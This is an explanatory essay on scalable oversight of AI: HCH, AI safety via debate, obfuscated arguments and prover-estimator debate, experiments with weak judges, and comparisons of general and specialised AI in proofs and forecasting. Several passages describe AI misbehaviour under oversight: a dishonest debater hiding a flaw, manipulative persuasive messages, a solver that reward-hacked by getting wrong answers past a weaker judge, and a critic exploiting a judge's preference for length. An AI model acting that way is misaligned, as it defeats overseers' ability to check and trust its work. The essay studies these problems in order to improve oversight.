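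HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an imaginary set-up in which a person answers a question and may pass subquestions to copies of the set-up. Each copy contains the same person, who can pass on further subquestions until the budget runs out.

Suppose a person wants to check whether a program that writes novels took a passage from one of about a million books. The person gives half of the books to one copy and half to another, and each copy splits its share the same way. After 20 splits, each copy at the bottom compares one book with the novel. The search uses about 2.1 million copies, but none of them has to check more than one book or combine more than two answers.

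In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method that needs far less human work. Two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. In the example, one debater claims that the novel is original, the other names a book and a page, and the judge compares two passages. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the accuser invents a passage, the other debater can show the judge the real page.

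The judge has so little to do because a debater has already found the passage. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano therefore asks separately whether debate or HCH would be universal if the AI systems always found the best possible statement, and whether training can produce systems that come close enough to this ideal. To make the search easier, he would let the debaters refer to individual examples from the rival's training data.

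Perfect optimisation has its own danger, because the most persuasive message may be manipulative. Christiano expects people to behave badly if they can receive arbitrarily complicated messages, so he would restrict the messages to a smaller set that people can handle sensibly. He thinks none of his proposals is likely to be universal without some additional mechanism.

### Four rivals that are hard to match

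Christiano tests the idea on four kinds of rival. Three of them search through many programs for one that correctly answers a set of past questions, then use it to answer new ones. The judge can see the past questions and answers.

The easiest program to match makes deductions from axioms it has learned. Suppose it plays poker, and one of its axioms is that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. With the help of HCH, the judge can follow the deductions and calculate how probable the axioms make the past answers. If the axioms make those answers much more probable than the alternatives do, the judge should trust the axioms, by Bayes's rule. The judge can then make the same deductions about a new hand.

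Suppose the judge gives an axiom an initial probability of one in a thousand. The axiom gives each of its answers a probability of 0.7, and 70 of 100 are right. This result is about 3,700 times as probable under the axiom as under coin flips, so the axiom's probability rises to about 79 per cent. But the initial probability has to allow for the rival's search. If the rival tried a million useless axioms, about 39 of them would get at least 70 answers right by luck. If 140 of 200 answers were right, luck would be a poor explanation even after a search of that size.

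If a program simulates a room atom by atom, the judge can test its physical laws in the same way, but also has to find Alice and Bob among the atoms. Christiano suggests searching for bridging hypotheses, which connect the atoms to everyday facts, such as the hypothesis that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice. If that cluster leaves the simulated room whenever the records show Alice going to lunch, the hypothesis gains support. Christiano gives no bound on how much computation this search would take.

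The hardest program to match uses an unfamiliar method whose only support is that it works. Christiano's example is a stock market forecaster that uses a table whose rows and columns stand for yes-or-no facts. Each entry is meant to be the probability that the row's fact and the column's fact are both true. The entries must satisfy constraints, some of which come from logical relations between the facts. If falling interest rates and rising profits together imply more borrowing, then "rates fall and profits rise" can't be more probable than "rates fall and borrowing grows". Among the tables that satisfy the constraints, the program chooses the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries.

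There is a mathematical argument for expecting such tables to be accurate, but Christiano doesn't think the judge can rely on it. The argument may be harder to find than the program, a version people can follow may be much longer, and other successful methods may have no such argument. The judge therefore has to rely on the program's success to interpret the table.

Christiano hopes that a preference for simple explanations will be enough. The judge could explain separately why the constraints hold and why the forecasts are good. Or it could explain both with one hypothesis about what the rows mean, plus the claim that the real world tends to fit tables with large determinants. If the separate explanations take 50 bits each and the combined one takes 60, the combined one has about a trillion times the prior probability. But Christiano has no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that covers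 this case. He also needs the combined explanation to be simpler exactly when we would accept it on reflection.

The remaining rival designs better reasoners, and may trust a new method before it has a track record. Christiano compares this with a programmer who writes a program that searches for proofs and passes them to a proof checker. The programmer expects the theorems to be correct because of how the program works, and needs only a few tests to catch mistakes in the code. A judge who dominates the designer also has such reasons to trust the new method.

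This argument has to work at every step of a chain of redesigns. If the judge had an independent 99 per cent chance of following each step, the chance of following 69 in a row would be about one half.

### What a judge with little time can settle

Irving and colleagues studied the power of debate by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. The judge can settle questions in P by itself, and questions in NP with the help of a single adviser, who can supply the certificate for a "yes" answer. Each additional round of debate seems to extend the range of questions further.

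If the number of rounds can also grow like a fixed power of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. They include finding perfect play in games with a limited number of moves.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half has only two, so he challenges that number. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second number. After two more challenges, she is claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can check.

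For the primes below 2^100, 100 challenges are enough. But Bob has to know the right totals, and the best known counting method would take roughly 2^50 steps, or about a quadrillion. The theorem shows what a judge could learn from ideal debaters, but it doesn't show that real debaters could do the computation required.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduced the work required of the honest debater. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Whichever debater is honest needs only slightly more time than the reasoning takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however many steps the argument has.

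Since people often disagree, another of their protocols uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and claims that three quarters of human raters would find a flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters about that study. The sample size depends on how much a small error in these probabilities could change the conclusion. Even if the conclusion changes by no more than the error, the published formula requires about 20 million judgements. This number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is far too large for practical use. A tighter proof might reduce it.

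Both protocols also require an argument that people could check in full given enough time. The stock market forecaster has no such argument, so these theorems don't help with Christiano's hardest case. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar protocols that use one AI system instead of two.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Alice could split her claim into subclaims and defend only the one that Bob challenges, which would save her from writing out the whole argument. But this lets her hide a mistake. Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can see that x is not prime by running the Miller–Rabin test, a quick calculation, so Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false. To find out which one, he would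 have to locate a factor, and no known method lets an ordinary computer do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he will probably choose a range where Alice is right and lose the debate.

This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. Bob's belief is justified, but the judge adopts Alice's. A judge who understood the quick test could settle this example, but in other cases the debaters may be unable to give the judge a checkable reason for doubt. The problem also arose unplanned in human debates in 2020. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that most of the questions in those debates were about simple but counterintuitive physics.

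In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give Bob an easier task. He estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains an amount equal to his error; if she is wrong, she loses that amount. The debate continues with the subclaim she chose, and a human judges the last subclaim.

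In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one at random and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, so she gains nothing on average. Bob can still be certain that x is not prime, because he can believe that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. If an honest Alice knew that all ten claims were true, she would gain 0.1 every time.

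The main theorem shows that whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average payoff to an amount proportional to how often her original answer is right, plus a small error. It also shows that an honest Alice can guarantee the full amount if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small chances of error in the subclaims can't add up to a large chance of error in the conclusion.

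A number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim is wrong with probability ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose Alice argues that most studies support a drug, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in July 2026, after finding an error in an earlier version of the theorem.

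For ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, a second theorem guarantees that a trained Alice answers more than 95 per cent of questions correctly, but its conditions are demanding. The assumptions can fail on at most about 2.4 questions in a million, and training must bring the debaters' payoffs within about 2.4 millionths of the best they could achieve. Bob's work grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so splitting a claim into ten takes him over 16 million times as much work as splitting it into two.

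The protocol rejects a true claim if every argument for it that Alice could find is unstable. This is safe for a supervisor, but it means prover-estimator debate is not fully universal, because a specialist's conclusion may be justified by an argument that depends entirely on a few delicate steps.

### Experiments with weaker judges

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate with a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. In later experiments with human judges, one- and two-turn debates about long texts did not help, but longer debates did when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see.

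Two recent experiments tested whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had two copies of the language model GPT-4o debate claims about COVID-19, and the debaters could cite reference sources. The judges held either mainstream or sceptical views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for debates about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of its 507 participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Both experiments also tested a single adviser, who argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time.

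| Experiment | Help for the judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

We can't calculate what share of the knowledge gap the judges closed without knowing how accurate the debaters were. If the debaters knew every answer, the judges closed about 19 per cent of the gap in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues and 28 per cent in the one by Carro and colleagues. In the second experiment, the judges who saw a debate started ten points below those with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve.

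Carro and colleagues found less consistent effects when AI models were the judges. When the judges' instructions contained no added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although this could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, compared with using the proposer alone, in three of the five pairs of models and had no clear effect in the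 other two.

In the three successful pairs, the judge closed almost all of the gap, scoring within three points of the critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. One checked solutions itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. A judge can therefore gain a stronger model's knowledge this way, but only if that model is better at assessing solutions and the judge checks its objections. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

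Very weak judges may do better if their advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average but slightly worsened the results of two stronger judges.

These experiments didn't train the debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's approval as its reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the solver's accuracy reached 74.7 per cent, compared with a peak of 72.6 without debate, and stayed near that level for much longer. Training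 on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap in the solver's accuracy, though this doesn't measure what the judge knew.

The result depended on limiting the critic's objections to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The limit stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws in detail.

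## How general AI systems compare with specialised ones

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but researchers can test existing general AI systems against human experts and systems built for one kind of problem. The main general systems are large language models, which companies train on text and code from many fields.

### What a fair test needs

The general system and the specialist should answer the same questions with the same information and tools. The specialist should be tested at its best, using a recent version and the instructions its designers intended. Neither should have seen the answers in training, because a memorised proof is little evidence that the system could have found it.

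A universal agent must solve every problem that a specialist solves, and average scores may not show whether a system does this, even when the test is fair. Suppose a general system solves 60 of 100 problems and a specialist solves 50. The general system may have solved all 50 of the specialist's problems, or as few as 10 of them. In the second case, it has the better average but missed 40 problems that the specialist solved. We have to compare the answers problem by problem to tell how many it missed.

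### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is a good place to start because Lean can check every proof, so nobody has to judge which system's argument is better. The specialised systems are provers, mostly language models trained to write Lean proofs.

*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) split the solutions in a textbook of mathematical analysis into single steps and gave each model eight attempts at each of 280 steps. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 gaps people had left open in their own Lean projects, so a model could rarely have seen the answers in training. Each model had 32 attempts. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) ran general coding agents on 100 proofs about software and listed their results beside the published scores of dedicated provers.

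| Test | Best general model | Best dedicated prover |
|---|---|---|
| 280 textbook proof steps | 87.9% | 39.6% |
| The 280 complete exercises they came from | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 open gaps in Lean projects | 20.5% | 11.3% |
| 100 proofs about software | 100% | 94% |

The general models lead in every row, but some comparisons are fairer than others. The provers that Xie and colleagues tested are small by current standards, with only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). GPT-5.6 Sol, which tied for first place on the proof steps, had also translated the problems into Lean, so their wording may have suited it. Two of the five general models did worse than the best prover on complete exercises, although both had easily beaten it on single steps. In the last row, the prover's access to tools and its number of attempts are unknown.

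Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, show that the comparison depends heavily on whether the specialist is tested at its best. They gave every model the same plain instructions. With 32 separate attempts, the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86 per cent of 50 competition problems. The designers of the specialised prover Goedel-Prover-V2 report that it solved 88.1 per cent of the full set of such problems when given the instructions they trained it on. The specialist may therefore be as good as the general model on the kind of problem it was trained for.

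However, the specialised models scored more than 20 percentage points below the weakest general model on problems that introduce new definitions. Klingner and colleagues suggest that the specialised models had adapted too closely to competition problems, which need little context. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the Goedel models seem to have run with a faulty setting that made them repeat answers.

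Specialised training still helps a model of a given size, although a much larger general model can often make up for the lack of it. In *MathAdv* (2026), training one model to prove theorems raised its score from 1.25 to 11.25 per cent, and adding a search procedure raised it to 16.56 per cent. The general model GPT-5.4 had only modest success on the same problems.

The gap is widest on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American competition for undergraduates. In June, *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported that its 32-billion-parameter prover solved 93 of them, and described it as the best open-source neural prover. A few months later, Lwin reported that Claude Opus 5, a general model, had solved all 672 at an average cost of $4.72 each. Lwin blocked access to the solutions during the test but made no claim about what the model had seen in training.

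Dedicated systems with more resources are much closer. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. But Numina-Lean-Agent runs on Claude, a general model, as Baudart and Lelarge (2026) point out in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 tools for Rocq, a different proof checker from Lean, and it solved 10 of the 12. Many dedicated provers have trained so heavily on Lean that they could not easily switch to Rocq.

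It is also hard to say what counts as one general system. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 of Lwin's 100 software problems through Codex, a program that lets the model edit files and run commands. The same model solved 67 at the same effort setting through a rival program, OpenCode. This difference is larger than most differences between models.

### Problems that the best system missed

SorryDB allows the comparison problem by problem. The best system was an agent based on Gemini Flash 3, which could search Lean's library and had up to 16 rounds to correct its mistakes. It solved 303 of the 1,000 gaps. All the systems together solved 357, so the best one missed 54 that at least one rival solved. A universal agent for this small group of rivals would have had to solve all 357.

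Lean's tactics are built-in commands that follow fixed rules. A selection of them solved 8.4 per cent of the gaps, including a few that none of the language models solved. On a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7.8 per cent and GPT 5.2 solved 6.2 per cent. Tactics are narrow, but they apply their rules exactly, while the language models sometimes relied on theorems that do not exist.

A general system can easily copy this advantage by running the same tactics before it tries anything else. This adds little computation if there are ten tactics, but it would add a lot for a class with millions of members, for the same reason that a mixture of experts comes to need too much computation to run.

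### Predicting the results of experiments

The second specialist in the opening example studies neural networks. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the results of this kind of research. They gave a model two ideas, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and asked it which would score better on a set of benchmarks. The 1,585 test pairs came from papers published after the model's training data ended.

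A specialised system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on about 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a search tool for papers, was right 77 per cent of the time. The general model o3 did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. On questions about language processing, the specialised system scored 64.4 per cent and a group of human experts scored 48.9 per cent.

The further training is the likely reason. Papers rarely explain which kinds of idea tend to disappoint, but someone can learn this by seeing thousands of results. The system was also right on 63.6 per cent of questions about unpublished ideas, so some of what it learned carried over to new cases. Much stronger general models have appeared since, and the result for o3 may not hold for them.

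### Forecasting tournaments

Questions about future events are a good test for the third specialist, the political forecaster, because nobody can train a model on answers that don't exist yet. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, announced in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems. It projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

AI systems improved faster than that on at least some measures. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

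Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes the two groups in the July results as statistically indistinguishable. This does not show that they are equally good, because a small difference can take many questions to detect. Suppose a type of event happens 80 per cent of the time, and one forecaster always gives it a probability of 0.8 while another always gives 0.75. The first gains only about 0.01 bits per question on average, while luck typically moves the difference on each question by about 0.17 bits. It takes about 1,080 independent questions before the average lead is twice the typical effect of luck on that average.

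*Tetlock Among the Machines* likens tournament wins to exhibition results because the conditions are not strict. Its writer works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but this caution goes against the company's interest. AI and human forecasters also don't have the same information. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take the writer a week, such as reading election results in Amharic. Many top human forecasters now use AI for research, so their scores no longer reflect human work alone.

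### Why specialised forecasters still lead

The most successful AI forecasters come from small companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

These specialised systems are built on general language models, so their lead comes from what the companies add. Mantic gives its system paywalled datasets. Other developers combine models from several companies and have them research different parts of a question and debate the answer. Developers can also test a system repeatedly on the same past event, whereas a human forecaster can't forget the outcome between attempts. They give the system only the data available before the event, check its prediction, change its instructions and try again.

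In Ebtekar and colleagues' theory, Mantic's datasets are background information that the general model lacks. The part of Mantic's lead that comes from these datasets should shrink if the general model has the same data. But a general model could in principle work out better instructions itself from the same past questions, given enough time. A rough estimate is that general models take six months to catch up by other means.

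Conditional forecasts are harder for AI. A government considering a law on AI testing, for example, needs to know how likely an accident is with and without the law. About a year before the article in Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at such questions than at ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still behind the top human forecasters on them. An AI system that wins a forecasting tournament may therefore still fail to match a political scientist on the questions that matter most for policy.

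### Networks trained on random programs

Sterkenburg notes that researchers regularly use Solomonoff induction to explain the success of deep learning, and Ebtekar and colleagues think that leading AI systems may roughly approximate it. The claim that they approximate it needs a more specific test, because almost any predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of language and time limit.

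In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next symbol in the output of random programs, each run with a time limit. Suppose a million of the sequences start with 1111, and 900,000 of these continue with another 1. The network minimises its log loss by giving another 1 a probability of 0.9. A mixture over the same programs would make the same forecast, because 90 per cent of the weight on programs that print 1111 is on those that print another 1 next. A network that learned its task perfectly would therefore predict as a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction does, without running any programs.

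Real training falls short of this because it uses a limited number of samples. If coin flips choose the programs, a particular 40-bit program comes up about once in a trillion draws. The network may never be trained on that program's output, and then nothing guarantees that it will predict the output well. The mixture, however, would fall behind the program by at most about 40 bits.

Ebtekar and colleagues add that, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, training on these sequences can't by itself explain good predictions on new ones. If the trained network predicts new sequences well, its design or the training method must already favour some patterns over others.

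Two projects from 2026 develop the approach. Aditya Cowsik and colleagues let the source of the random programs evolve together with the network, so the training still needs no real data. A group led by Shaw trained a network to approximate the minimum description length principle. This principle selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data, whereas Solomonoff induction keeps all the hypotheses and weights them.

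There is also some evidence that ordinary networks favour simple patterns. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that a wide network with randomly chosen parameters is disproportionately likely to compute something that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search for parameters that fit the data will therefore tend to find a relatively simple rule. But Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the result extends from narrow networks to short programs, or from random search to the methods companies use to train their models.

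### Language models as compressors

Any predictor can be used to compress data through arithmetic coding, which stores a sequence in about as many bits as the predictor's total log loss on it. For example, the forecaster who loses 0.72 bits a day could record 1,000 days of rain and dry weather in about 720 bits instead of 1,000. Compression tests therefore measure the same loss that the regret bounds limit.

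In 2024 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, predicted images and speech well enough to compress them more than formats designed for each. It reduced patches of images to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG, and speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC.

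However, unpacking the compressed files requires a copy of Chinchilla. Its 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the saving on a gigabyte of images is tiny by comparison. PNG and FLAC are also not the strongest possible specialists, because they are designed to run quickly on ordinary devices, which limits how well they can predict.

David Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues later trained much smaller networks and counted the networks' own size as part of the compressed data. At best, these networks compressed unfamiliar audio to 49 per cent of its original size, compared with 54 per cent for FLAC. But they were generally poor at compressing kinds of data missing from their training. A small network trained only on text, for example, was little use for compressing sound. Chinchilla's success with images and speech may therefore depend on its size, and that success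 is weak evidence that neural networks in general come close to universal induction.

### From some specialists to all of them

A general system could match every specialist in a test and still not be universal. If 3 per cent of the specialists in a class could beat it, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that it would match all of 100 specialists drawn at random. After such a result, we could be fairly confident that fewer than 3 per cent can beat it, but in a class of a million that could still be almost 30,000 specialists.

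Putnam's diagonal argument also implies that for every AI system that runs on a computer, there is at least one specialised agent it can't match. No benchmark includes this agent, and we might not care about it, since the sequence it predicts is unrelated to theorems, experiments or elections.

The specialists in real tests are also far from a random sample. Researchers choose public systems and problems whose answers someone can check within months. Public benchmarks are unlikely to include a company that keeps its data private or a mathematician with an unpublished method, and these are the specialists whose knowledge a general system has had the least chance to learn.
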